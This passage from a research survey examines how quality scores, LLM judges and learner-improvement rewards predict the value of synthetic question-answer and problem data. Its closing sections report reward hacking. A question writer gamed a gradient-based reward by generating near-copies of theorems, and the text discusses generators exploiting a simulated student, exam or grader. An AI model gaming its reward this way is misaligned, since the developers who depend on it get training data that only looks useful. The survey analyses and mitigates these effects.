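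*FineInstructions* (2026) describes a typical system, which turns documents into instructions and answers. A judge model with 3.8 billion parameters grades each pair from 1 (irrelevant) to 5 (answers the request with nothing vague or repetitive), and the system keeps pairs graded 4 or higher. The judge also removes answers that the source document doesn't support, much as a QAP filter removes questions that don't fit their answers.

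How well quality scores predict the value of data depends partly on the model that assigns them. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) tested how often models chose the better of two continuations of a text. Llama-3.1-8B was no better than guessing, choosing correctly 45% to 56% of the time depending on the kind of text. The much larger Llama-3.3-70B chose correctly 66% to 85% of the time. The models tended to choose a continuation that seemed complete over one that fitted the context.

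### Cleaner labels without a better classifier

Even an accurate grade may not predict what a model learns. Ha Xuan, Tran-Truong and Le (2026) tested this in *When Audit Quality Fails to Predict Downstream Utility* on two tasks, sorting news by topic and identifying sentiment, in Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba. They call each of the eight combinations of task and language a cell.

In each cell, a language model received 64 human-labeled examples and wrote up to 192 new ones. Five selection methods each kept 64 of the new examples. For each method, a small classifier was trained on the 64 human examples and the 64 selected ones, then tested on real text. The result is the classifier's Macro-F1, which is the average of its F1 scores for each label. F1 here is calculated from correct labels instead of matching words.

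A second language model judged whether each new example had the correct label and rated its quality. The AlpaGasus and DEITA methods imitate published ones. The two CoSDA methods, which the researchers designed themselves, reject examples that are too close to the test data, that reveal the label through a superficial feature such as length, or whose label doesn't change as expected when the generator rewrites the topic or sentiment.

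| How the method chose 64 examples | Labels judged correct | Judged quality | Diversity | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 64, no selection | 0.767 | 0.662 | 0.593 | 0.167 |
| AlpaGasus: highest judged quality | 0.890 | 0.749 | 0.590 | 0.202 |
| DEITA: quality, complexity and diversity | 0.869 | 0.737 | 0.649 | 0.128 |
| CoSDA-EQ: checks, then a random choice | 0.836 | 0.718 | 0.604 | 0.133 |
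| CoSDA-V2: checks, then a ranking | 0.904 | 0.746 | about 0.60 | 0.163 |

CoSDA-V2 had the most labels judged correct, but its classifiers did slightly worse than those trained on the first 64 examples. Ha Xuan and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between judged label correctness and Macro-F1 within each cell. It was positive in four cells and negative in four, and averaged 0.04.

The best-performing method, AlpaGasus, keeps the examples that the judge rates highest. The experiment is therefore evidence against relying on judged label correctness, but much weaker evidence against grading by language models in general. Ranking the five methods by judged quality gives a correlation of 0.30 with Macro-F1, compared with 0.10 for label correctness.

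All these differences are uncertain. The researchers used one random seed, and the 95% confidence interval for the advantage over no selection runs from −0.020 to 0.093 for AlpaGasus and from −0.079 to 0.078 for CoSDA-V2. With only five methods, a rank correlation is significant at the usual 5% level only if the two rankings agree perfectly or are exact opposites.

The classifiers also learned very little. If three labels are equally common, a classifier that gives every text the same label has a Macro-F1 of 0.167, the same as the average without selection. In six of the eight cells, at least two methods have identical scores to three decimal places, probably because their classifiers gave nearly every text the same label. In the other two cells, Swahili news and Hausa sentiment, all five scores differ, and the rank correlations are 0.87 and 0.90. Two cells chosen after seeing the results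 are weak evidence, but they suggest judged correctness might predict usefulness fairly well when a classifier learns enough for the choice of data to matter.

When Ha Xuan and colleagues excluded three cells where nearly all the classifiers had the same score, the correlation between the methods' average label correctness and average Macro-F1 rose from 0.10 to 0.50. They say the exclusion strengthens their finding, because AlpaGasus's lead over CoSDA-V2 widened to 0.226 against 0.163. But the higher correlation is evidence against the finding, though weak evidence, because a correlation of at least 0.50 among five methods arises by chance more than one time in five.

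They suspect that CoSDA-V2's strict checks removed examples the classifier needed. But in the cells where CoSDA-V2 did worse than no selection, 23% of the examples it kept failed those checks, compared with 8% in the cells where it did better. The method may have run out of good candidates in the cells where it did worse.

### Can a grade identify the best generator?

A developer also has to choose which language model will write the data. *Evaluating Language Models as Synthetic Data Generators* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) compared six models from 2024 using AgoraBench, a benchmark that covers mathematics, programming and general instructions. In each subject, the models wrote new problems with answers, answered existing problems, and improved existing examples, for nine settings in total. Each model produced 10,000 examples per setting.

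Kim and colleagues trained the same student model, Llama-3.1-8B, on each set and calculated the "performance gap recovered":

$$\text{PGR} = 100 \times \frac{s_{\text{student}} - s_{\text{base}}}{s_{\text{reference}} - s_{\text{base}}}$$

Here s is a test score, the base is Llama-3.1-8B before this training, and the reference is Meta's instruction-tuned version of it. If the base scores 40, the reference 60 and the student 45, PGR is 25%. A negative PGR means the student did worse than the base.

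The table shows some of the results for newly written problems. GPT-4o graded the quality of the answers from 1 to 5.

| Generator | Problem-solving score | Answer quality, mathematics | PGR, mathematics | Answer quality, programming | PGR, programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.9 | 3.72 | 20.6 | 3.95 | 73.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.5 | 3.39 | 8.9 | 4.03 | 23.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.4 | 3.96 | 16.1 | 3.96 | 41.9 |
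| Llama-3.1-405B | 75.0 | 3.20 | 10.4 | 3.74 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 69.6 | 2.97 | 9.6 | 3.59 | 58.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.2 | 1.99 | 6.5 | 2.51 | 55.7 |

A generator's skill at solving problems poorly predicted the value of its data. Across the nine settings, skill either explained less than 10% of the variance in PGR or had no significant relationship with it. In programming, the weakest model's problems were far more useful than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, even though GPT-4o graded Claude's answers highest and the weakest model's lowest.

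The judge's grades were a better guide in mathematics. Their rank correlation with PGR is 0.77 for mathematics and −0.31 for programming. For general instructions it is 0.94, but language models also grade the tests in that subject, so the students may have scored well partly by learning a style that such judges grade highly. Each correlation is calculated from six generators, and the researchers trained with a single seed.

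Kim and colleagues then combined nine measures, including answer quality, the difficulty and diversity of the problems, and the generator's own problem-solving score. They reduced these to five components, which together explained 32.5% of the variance in PGR, well above what skill explains alone. That figure describes the fit to existing results, and predictions for a new generator would probably be worse. The paper also reports a figure of 93.4% as variance in PGR, but this is the share of the nine measures' own variance that the five components keep.

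The number of examples could matter more than the choice of generator. In mathematics and general instructions, 50,000 examples from GPT-4o-mini trained a better student model than 10,000 from GPT-4o and cost less than a third as much.

### Better-rated question-answer pairs

*Corpus Quality Improves, Retrieval Utility Does Not* (Shin and Kim, 2026) studies a commercial system that turns conference talks into question-answer pairs. The system has two optional stages. One corrects the transcript before a language model writes the pairs, and the other grades the finished pairs and rewrites or discards those with low grades. Shin and Kim ran the system on 40 Korean talks about medicine and finance with neither stage, each stage alone, and both, which gave four sets of about 2,700 pairs.

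Four language models and six human experts rated a sample from 1 to 5. Shin and Kim then asked six small language models 115 questions about the talks, each time giving them the three most relevant pairs from one of the sets.

| Stages used | Rating by language models | Rating by experts | Accuracy with the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.81 | 3.36 | 0.767 |
| Transcript correction | 3.90 | 3.46 | 0.706 |
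| Grading and rewriting | 3.84 | 3.46 | 0.785 |
| Both | 3.99 | 3.58 | 0.748 |

The pairs were clearly valuable, since accuracy without them was only 0.231. Using both stages produced the best ratings but did not improve accuracy. Before the experiment, Shin and Kim set 0.045 as the smallest gain worth having, and the 90% interval for the effect of both stages, −0.040 to 0.001, is entirely below that. Human experts agreed with the language models here, so a faulty judge doesn't explain the result.

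A better explanation may be that the grading stage mostly improved how the answers read, while the accuracy test depended on the facts in them. Its instructions forbade adding facts, it left about two thirds of the pairs unchanged, and fewer than 1% of its rewrites changed a number or a technical term. A reader might well prefer the polished set.

The main experiment gave models the pairs when they answered, so it did not measure what a model learns by training on them. Shin and Kim did fine-tune models as a side check and found no benefit from either stage. In the main experiment, they had excluded test questions whose reference answers shared more wording with one version of the pairs than another. With those questions included, the set from both stages was 0.023 ahead instead of 0.020 behind.

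*CuratorKIT* (2026) reports more favorable results from fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model on generated data, with and without two filters. Filtering improved every measure, but the gain depended on the generator. It raised ROUGE-L from 0.523 to 0.539 with a 1.7-billion-parameter generator, but only from 0.573 to 0.576 with an 8-billion-parameter one. Switching to the larger generator raised ROUGE-L about three times as much as filtering the smaller one's output.

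Training on generated question-answer pairs can also make a model worse. In *DataPrep-Bench*, Liang, Cai and colleagues (2026) had several systems write pairs from textbooks and other long documents, added the pairs to a general set of 15,000 instructions, and fine-tuned models on the mixture. The resulting models were often worse than those trained on the general instructions alone. But one system's pairs raised Llama-3.1-8B's results in finance by nearly 20 points. Because the results vary so much, a score that could identify the good sets before training would be very useful.

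### Comparing the data with the real task

A judge can give a high grade to a well-written example that is unlike anything in the task. In *SynQuE*, Chen and Zhong (2025) tested ways to rank whole datasets when a developer has only a small sample of real inputs, without their answers. Most of the scores use embeddings, which represent each example as a list of numbers so that similar examples are close together.

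One of these, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares average similarities:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \bar{k}_{RR} + \bar{k}_{SS} - 2\bar{k}_{RS}$$

The three terms are the average similarity between two real examples, between two synthetic examples, and between a real and a synthetic example. If these are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.5, MMD² is 0.4. If the third term rises to 0.65, MMD² falls to 0.1, which means the synthetic data is closer to the real data.

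Proxy-A-distance (PAD) trains a classifier to tell real examples from synthetic ones and rates a dataset as better when the classifier often fails. MAUVE penalizes datasets that contain unrealistic examples or lack kinds of examples found in the real data. Mean distance to medoid (MDM) doesn't use the real examples. It measures only diversity, as the average distance between each synthetic example and the central example of its cluster. LENS, the researchers' own score, has a language model describe how the real and synthetic examples differ, then uses the description to judge which set each example came from.

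Chen and Zhong tested the scores on financial sentiment, turning questions into database queries, image classification and planning actions on websites. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the results of models trained on the datasets. They reversed MMD² and PAD so that a higher value of any score should predict better results.

| Task | MMD² | PAD | MAUVE | MDM | LENS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
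| Sentiment | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Database queries | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Images | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.15 | −0.30 | 0.08 |
| Websites | −0.02 | 0.11 | −0.09 | −0.11 | 0.15 |

Every score was informative about the data's value on the two text tasks. For sentiment, the three datasets that PAD ranked highest had an average F1 of 55.3, compared with 49.6 across all 32 datasets. For database queries, selecting MAUVE's top three datasets raised average accuracy from 37.8% to 43.8%. PAD's correlation rose from 0.16 to 0.59 when Chen and Zhong used 50 real queries instead of 25.

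The scores were weak predictors for images and websites. Chen and Zhong recommend LENS for complex tasks, but its correlation on websites was only 0.15, and selecting by MMD² gave slightly better datasets. The selection test left little room for improvement because it kept the top three of only five datasets per website.

Liang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with larger public datasets. They measured the MMD between each candidate dataset and a trusted dataset on the same subject. This score predicted results better than any other in four of six subjects, with correlations above 0.70 in mathematics, science and medicine. Quality ratings and diversity measures were less reliable, and some predicted gains in one case and losses in another. No score worked well for finance or law.

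The high correlations may partly reflect an easy comparison. In the medical comparison, only one of the eight candidate datasets was about medicine. A score could do well there by being highest for that dataset, even if it didn't distinguish good medical data from bad.

### Diversity in mathematics problems

Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, separated closeness to real data from coverage of it. Let a be the average distance from a generated example to its nearest reference example. Let b be the smallest average distance when the generated examples must be matched to all the reference examples in equal shares, and let c be the average distance between two reference examples. Then

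$$\text{fidelity} = e^{-a/c}, \qquad \text{diversity} = e^{-(b-a)/c}$$

Suppose two reference problems lie at 0 and 10 on a line. Then c is 5, counting each problem's distance to itself. If both generated problems lie at 1, a is 1 and b is 5, because one of them has to be matched to the problem at 10, so fidelity is 0.82 and diversity is 0.45. Moving one generated problem to 9 leaves fidelity the same and raises diversity to 1.

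The researchers made seven training sets from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Each set had about 7,400 problems, which GPT-4.1 wrote by rewriting between 7 and 740 originals. The researchers fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on each set. Diversity correlated with accuracy on GSM8K's test at 0.973, while fidelity had a correlation of −0.670 that was not significant.

This agrees with the earlier evidence that paraphrases teach a model less than new questions do. But the test was an easy one for the diversity score, because the researchers varied diversity and kept fidelity nearly constant. Ranking the sets by their number of original problems would have worked just as well. A harder test would use datasets from unrelated sources, which differ in many ways at once. In the African-language experiment, DEITA selected the most diverse examples, but the classifiers trained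 on them performed worst.

### Why some scores predicted better

One difference is how widely the datasets varied. Suppose a score has a correlation of r with usefulness across a broad range of datasets. If a developer compares a group whose scores have only u times the original spread, and the relationship is a straight line with equally large errors everywhere, the correlation within that group is

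$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

A score could rank very different datasets well and still be nearly useless for choosing among those that have already passed a filter. If its correlation with usefulness (r) is 0.8 across all datasets, and the standard deviation of scores among the filtered ones is a quarter as large (u), the correlation among the filtered ones (r′) is only 0.32. The GSM8K sets differed a hundredfold in the number of original problems, but in the African-language experiment, the four methods that used any selection each had 84% to 90% of their labels judged correct.

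Information about the real task can help too. Both PAD and MMD would give lower scores to excellent medical questions if the real task were finance, whereas a judge with a general rubric might not. But MDM, which uses no real examples, had the highest correlation for sentiment and the second highest for database queries. Relevance probably mattered less there because the generators had written every dataset for the right task. Comparing data with the task also depends on embeddings that capture what matters. Chen and Zhong think that embeddings lose much of the detail in long descriptions of web pages, which would explain the poor results there.

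A score also helps only if it measures a quality the data lacks. If a weak generator makes many mistakes, removing them should help, which fits the larger gain that *CuratorKIT* reports for its smallest generator. When most answers are already correct, coverage may matter more. Shin and Kim's original pairs contained almost no transcription errors, so either stage had little to repair.

Finally, a score can be informative about a whole dataset but not about single examples. *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (2025) compared the scores of original examples with those of the new examples that a model wrote from them. The two scores in each pair were almost unrelated, but the median scores of whole datasets were strongly correlated. This suggests that choosing individual high-scoring examples to imitate is less reliable than choosing a good dataset, though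 the comparison doesn't show that either score predicts learning.

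## What happens when usefulness itself is the training signal?

A developer can reward the generator for how much a learner gains from a question, instead of using scores such as BLEU and QAP. In experiments, the learner usually did better with this method than with questions chosen using other scores, often by several points. But the learner in the final test was usually the same model used to compute the reward, and measuring a gain takes far more computation than calculating a score.

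### A simulated student takes an exam

Lee, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Which Questions Improve Learning the Most?*, built a system called QUEST that estimates how much each question helps a simulated student. It works through a textbook chapter as follows:

1. A generator reads each section, along with the sections before it, and writes one question.
2. A second model answers the question from general knowledge, without seeing the textbook.
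3. The simulated student reads only the question-answer pairs and takes the exam from the end of the chapter. Its instructions are to write "I don't know" if the pairs don't cover something.
4. A fourth model grades each exam answer from 0 to 1.

GPT-4o-mini plays all four roles. The utility of pair i is

$$u_i = \alpha\,(s_{\{i\}} - s_{\emptyset}) + (1-\alpha)\,(s_{\text{all}} - s_{\text{all without } i})$$

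where s is the exam score with the named pairs and α is 0.5. The first difference is the gain from adding the pair when the student has nothing else, and the second is the loss from removing it when the student has everything.

Suppose the student scores 0.20 with no pairs, 0.36 with only this pair, 0.60 with all the pairs and 0.54 with all but this one. The pair adds 0.16 on its own and 0.06 to the rest of the set, so its utility is the average, 0.11. If another pair covered the same facts, removing this one would not lower the score, and its utility would fall to 0.08. The average is a compromise between the first difference, which would give both duplicates full credit, and the second, which would give them none.

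Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the generator only on questions with a utility of at least 0.1. They trained on 20 chapters from each of five textbooks and tested on five later chapters. The table gives the simulated student's exam scores out of 100.

| Source of the questions | Microbiology | Chemistry | Economics | Sociology | US history | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 45.8 | 9.2 | 0.3 | 61.2 | 3.2 | 23.9 |
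| Simple prompt | 62.3 | 39.7 | 40.3 | 60.7 | 19.4 | 44.5 |
| Prompt with five exam questions as examples | 61.6 | 45.6 | 46.8 | 62.4 | 15.8 | 46.4 |
| Prompt to reason before writing | 61.4 | 45.4 | 45.9 | 61.1 | 18.6 | 46.5 |
| Fine-tuning on real exam questions | 65.4 | 23.9 | 46.1 | 64.2 | 20.2 | 44.0 |
| Fine-tuning on high-utility questions | 75.6 | 45.7 | 58.2 | 64.9 | 31.1 | 55.1 |

Training on utility produced an average score of 55.1, compared with 46.5 for the best alternative. Lee and colleagues call this an 18.5% improvement. The difference is 8.6 points, or roughly 26 of the about 307 exam questions in the test chapters. Almost all of the gain came from microbiology, economics and US history. In chemistry and sociology, the best alternative was less than a point behind.

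Fine-tuning on real exam questions did slightly worse than a simple prompt on average, and far worse in chemistry. One likely reason is that exam questions are written to test what students know, and their answers may not teach much.

### Utility and the scores that were meant to predict it

Lee and colleagues compared utility with five other measures of the same generated questions. Salience is a language model's 1-to-5 rating of how important it is for the text to answer the question. Expected information gain is the drop in a model's uncertainty about the answer after it receives the answer's first token. The other three are the type of thinking a question requires and two measures of its similarity to the closest exam question.

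| Measure | Correlation with utility |
|---|---|
| Salience | 0.097 |
| Expected information gain | −0.022 |
| Type of thinking, from recall to creation | 0.120 |
| Similarity in meaning to an exam question | 0.250 |
| ROUGE overlap with an exam question | 0.040 |

The exams average only 7 to 14 questions per training chapter, so a single estimate of utility is probably noisy, which would pull all of these correlations toward zero. Measuring information gain from only the first token is also crude. The correlations alone are therefore not strong evidence that the other measures are useless.

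A training experiment by Lee and colleagues gives better evidence. They fine-tuned some generators on questions with the top salience rating and others on questions with positive information gain. Each generator improved on the score used to select its training questions, but exam results did not improve. Selecting questions by utility gave the best exam results in every subject.

Utility may favor questions with long answers, because the student learns only from the question-answer pairs. "What are the 'Twelve Principles of Green Chemistry'?", which calls for a long list, had low salience but high utility. A question about what happens to an atom's charge when it gains or loses electrons, which can be answered in one sentence, had high salience but low utility. Giving every generator the same total length of answers would show how much answer length contributed to QUEST's gain.

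Eight volunteers read textbook sections, each with three questions and their answers. One question scored high only on utility, one only on salience and one only on information gain. The volunteers worked on related exam problems and then rated the questions, giving 107 usable sets of ratings. The high-utility questions averaged 3.96 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 2.97 for the high-salience questions and 3.00 for the high-information-gain questions. Rated usefulness had a correlation of 0.321 with utility, −0.007 with salience and −0.219 with information gain.

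The experiment supports utility as a better guide than the other two scores, but it measures only what people thought was useful. Nobody graded the volunteers' exam answers, so it doesn't show that they learned more from the high-utility questions. The volunteers all had a background in computer science, and choosing questions that were high on only one score probably made the differences larger than they would be among ordinary questions.

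Lee and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They generated only one question per section and simulated only one kind of student, although prior knowledge affects which questions help. Utility also depends on the exam, so a question that prompts deeper thought would have low utility if the exam rewards memorization. The researchers do not claim that QUEST simulates human learning correctly, and they advise against using it to judge questions that real students ask.

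### Rewarding better answers instead of human wording

Question rewriting is a simpler task that allows a direct comparison between a reward for resembling human text and a reward for usefulness. In *Reinforced Question Rewriting for Conversational Question Answering*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022) trained a model to rewrite questions from conversations for a QA model that sees only one question at a time. For example, "What happened after he was fired?" becomes "What happened after Aynsley Dunbar was fired?" A rewrite is useful if the QA model answers it correctly, and the QA model needs no further training.

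The researchers first trained BART on human rewrites, then continued training it with one of three rewards, using Zhang and Bansal's method. The rewards were ROUGE-L similarity to the human rewrite, the F1 of the QA model's answer, and the QA model's confidence, meaning the highest probability it assigned to any phrase in the passage.

| Rewriter | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
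| People | – | – | 42.41 | 54.53 |
| BART, no reward | 39.33 | 74.00 | 41.26 | 53.60 |
| BART, ROUGE-L reward | 39.52 | 74.01 | 41.33 | 53.74 |
| BART, F1 reward | 37.79 | 72.09 | 41.91 | 54.27 |
| BART, confidence reward | 34.18 | 68.21 | 41.91 | 54.61 |

The ROUGE-L reward changed very little, probably because BART had already learned to imitate human rewrites. Both QA rewards raised F1 by a statistically significant amount but lowered BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L, so a developer who chose by BLEU-4 would have rejected the two most useful rewriters. The F1 gains were only 0.7 and 1.0 points, but human rewrites scored only 0.9 points above BART's, so there was little room to improve. The confidence reward roughly matched human rewrites. Chen and colleagues emphasize its higher F1, but the lead is only 0.08 points and its EM is lower.

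The confidence reward is nearly the same as the answerability reward that lowered all of Xie and colleagues' human ratings. It may have been safer here because the person in the conversation had already decided what to ask. A rewriter can add detail to make the QA model more confident, but it has less freedom than a question generator to switch to an easier question. The rewriter did add a lot of detail, such as the airfield, the date and the time (10:22 p.m.) in a question about what Charles Lindbergh did after landing.

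In a comparison of 200 pairs, judges preferred these rewrites 105 times and human ones 58 times. But the judges were choosing the rewrite with more accurate context and details, which favors longer rewrites. The details were also sometimes wrong. One rewrite gave the baseball player Red Schoendienst the first name Don.

### Rewarding a learner's improvement

QUEST's student and this QA model keep their parameters fixed while the generator is evaluated, but finding out whether text is useful as training data requires training a model on it. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) made this usefulness the reward in *Self-Adapting Language Models*. Their system, SEAL, comes close to turning QA-based evaluation into a training signal, although it mostly writes statements instead of questions.

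A 7-billion-parameter language model reads a SQuAD passage and writes a list of facts that follow from it. A copy of the model trains on the list and then answers human-written questions about the passage without seeing it. For each of 50 passages, the researchers tested five lists, kept the one that produced the best answers, and fine-tuned the generator on the lists they had kept. After two rounds, they tested it on 200 new passages with 974 questions:

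| Text used for training | Accuracy, one passage at a time (%) | Accuracy, all 200 passages together (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The passage and facts from the original model | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| The passage and facts from GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| The passage and facts from the rewarded model | 47.0 | 43.8 |

The reward added 7.3 points, or about 71 more correct answers, when the model learned one passage at a time. It added only 2.8 points when the model learned all the passages together, which is closer to how a developer would use a synthetic dataset. Part of the improvement may come from length, since Zweiger and colleagues found that the rewarded model wrote more detailed lists and that prompting for longer lists also helped.

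In *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) used a similar reward to train a model to write mathematics problems. Their system, SOAR, starts with two copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a set of problems that the model failed to solve in 128 attempts each. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes little progress on such problems because the model is almost never right and so earns almost no reward.

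One copy, the question writer, produces sets of 64 problems with answers. The other copy, the solver, trains on a set for 10 steps and then attempts 64 of the hard problems. The reward for the whole set is the change in the solver's accuracy from before training. The question writer never sees the hard problems, so it cannot paraphrase them.

Sundaram and colleagues then trained new solvers on the best generated problems and half of the hard ones, and tested them on the other half. On problems from the MATH dataset, solvers trained on hard problems alone found a right answer to 9.6% of the test problems within 32 attempts. Adding the generated problems raised this by 9.3 points. On HARP, another collection of competition problems, the gain was 4.2 points. These gains were about 75% and 50% as large as those from adding 6,750 real, mostly easier problems instead.

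They also trained question writers with the same procedure but a reward that took less compute and was highest for problems of medium difficulty. The resulting problems were less useful and much less varied. The effective number of different topics among 128 problems was 34.9 for the untrained question writer, 32.0 and 34.7 for the writers rewarded for improvement, and 10.8 for those rewarded for medium difficulty. One of the three writers rewarded for medium difficulty produced problems that barely improved the solver, though three is too few to say how often this would happen.

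Correct answers mattered less than one might expect. A language model judged only 32.8% of SOAR's best problems to have a fully correct answer, compared with 55% of the problems from the difficulty reward. One sampled problem asks for "the value of x" in an equation that doesn't determine x, and gives the answer as 2. Such problems did little harm, possibly because the solver trains by reinforcement learning. If none of its attempts match a wrong answer, they all earn the same reward and the problem has no effect. A QA model that trains directly on the answers would learn the wrong answers too.

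### Has the proxy only moved?

A simulated student's exam score is still a proxy metric if the developer cares about real students. Goodhart's law applies to it, so a generator could learn to exploit the simulated student, the exam or the grader.

QUEST's student is supposed to know nothing, yet it scored 61.2 in sociology and 45.8 in microbiology with no study material. In economics it scored 0.3 without any pairs and 40.3 with questions from a simple prompt. Part of that rise could come from pairs that mention a topic and so lead the model to use what it already knows instead of writing "I don't know".

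The score also depends heavily on which model simulates the student. When Lee and colleagues gave the same questions and answers to the larger GPT-4o, the chemistry score fell from 41.4 to 17.3, while the economics score rose from 39.8 to 47.6. Changing the student model can therefore shift the score by more than the gain from training on utility.

*KT4EQG* (2026), a system that writes exercises for individual students, shows how circular such an evaluation can be. It uses a knowledge-tracing model, which predicts from a student's past answers which questions the student will get right. After each exercise, the model updates its estimate of what the student knows, assuming that the practice succeeded. The exam score is the same model's prediction of how the student would then do. The score therefore measures how well the exercises suit the model's assumptions about learning, so it can rise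 without any student learning anything.

The objection has a good reply, at least for rewards that measure real training. A fragment like "who in anglicans ?" may lead a QA model to the intended answer, but it earns a reward for improvement only if it changes how a learner answers other, human-written questions. The final tests also used chapters, passages or problems that had played no part in the reward. SOAR's two sets of problems raised scores on OlympiadBench, a third collection, by about 3 and 6 points, although problems from the difficulty reward did as well as one of those sets.

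The strength of the objection depends on who will use the questions. Chen and colleagues rewarded the rewriter using the QA model that would later answer the questions, so they were measuring usefulness to the real user. A developer who wants training data for one model is in a similar position. The objection is much stronger for classroom questions, or for a dataset that many different models will use. QUEST, SEAL and SOAR all tested their trained generators with the model that had supplied the reward, so their results don't show whether a different learner would benefit as much.

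### What measuring usefulness costs

QUEST is cheap because its simulated student only reads the question-answer pairs. Each pair needs two exams, one with that pair alone and one with all the others, so a microbiology chapter with about 16 pairs needs around 35 exams. The simulations took 5,479 model calls for US history, costing $0.53, and 10,456 for microbiology, costing $0.98. Fine-tuning the generator cost about $5 each time.

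Training a learner for every reward takes far more compute. Each evaluation in SEAL took 30 to 45 seconds. With 50 passages, five lists per passage and three repetitions per list, one round required 750 small training runs and about six hours on two H100 processors. A SQuAD-sized training set would need a much longer run for each reward.

The reward can also be too imprecise to learn from. In SOAR, all 64 problems in a set receive the same reward, so useless problems are rewarded as much as useful ones. One more correct answer among the 64 hard problems raises accuracy by 1.6 points. Sundaram and colleagues repeated each training run and averaged the results to reduce noise, which took more compute. *GASP* (2026), which trains a generator of programming problems, notes that such rewards can be sparse or noisy when the target problems are extremely hard.

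### Cheaper estimates of improvement

Most systems that train a question writer against a solver therefore reward difficulty. *CasePlay* (2026), which generates medical questions from case reports, uses a common formula:

$$r = 1 - 2\,\lvert \text{acc} - 0.5 \rvert$$

Here acc is the share of the solver's attempts that are correct. The reward is 1 if the solver is right half the time and 0.2 if it is right 90% of the time. The solver has to attempt the questions anyway, so computing the reward adds almost no work. But badly posed questions can pass as moderately hard ones, as with R-Zero's filter, and the solver can learn very different things from two equally difficult questions. *CasePlay* adds a second reward in which the solver scores the question's quality against a rubric.

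*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) uses a similar method for theorem proving, multiplying the difficulty reward by a score from a guide model. The researchers wrote the guide's instructions after looking for flaws in the problems generated during a long trial run. Pratt and colleagues found that it helped to reward questions that were too easy more than those that were too hard, possibly because unclear questions tend to look too hard.

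*CompassPlay* (2026) estimates improvement without training the solver on each problem. Training on a problem pushes the solver's parameters in some direction, and the method checks whether that direction would also help on a set of reference problems. If g is the gradient of the solver's loss on the new problem and g_ref is the gradient on the reference problems, a small training step of size η lowers the reference loss by about η(g · g_ref). The reward is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

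$$r = \frac{g \cdot g_{\text{ref}}}{\lVert g \rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{ref}} \rVert}$$

In a model with two parameters, gradients of (3, 4) and (1, 0) would give a reward of 3/5, or 0.6. Doubling the first gradient would double the predicted improvement but leave the cosine at 0.6, so a large gradient alone doesn't raise a problem's reward.

The researchers tested this reward on a 7-billion-parameter programming model that wrote and solved its own coding problems. The reference set was 32 mathematics problems, which the model did not see while writing its coding problems. They also built their own version of SOAR for comparison.

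| Reward for the question writer | GPU-hours | Final coding accuracy (%) | Final mathematics accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 71 | 57.60 | 47.93 |
| Gradient direction | 95 | 59.20 | 50.56 |
| Measured improvement (SOAR) | 109 | 42.15 | 33.16 |

The SOAR result is weak evidence against measuring improvement directly. It comes from one run of a version that differed from the original in five ways, and the model finished below its starting accuracy of 46.63% on coding and 40.54% on mathematics. The comparison between the gradient method and the difficulty reward is fairer, but the gradient method used a third more computing. At 69 GPU-hours each, it led by 1.0 point on coding and 0.7 on mathematics.

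The gradient reward can be exploited too. In a second experiment, on proving theorems, the question writer saw a theorem that the solver had already proved, and the reference was the gradient for that proof. An exact copy of the theorem would have nearly the same gradient and earn close to the maximum reward. By the 75th round of training, 96% of the eligible new theorems were near-copies, many differing only in variable names. The reference was a poor target because the solver could already prove that theorem. The estimate was still sound, since training on a copy would improve the solver's proof of the original.

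The researchers fixed this by multiplying the reward by the fraction of words that the new theorem did not share with the original, which kept copying below 0.5% from the 60th round on. With this change, the system needed 40% fewer GPU-hours than with the difficulty reward to prove the same number of target theorems. By round 150, however, the totals were nearly equal, at 2,031 and 2,010 theorems proved out of 3,323, and each method was run only once.
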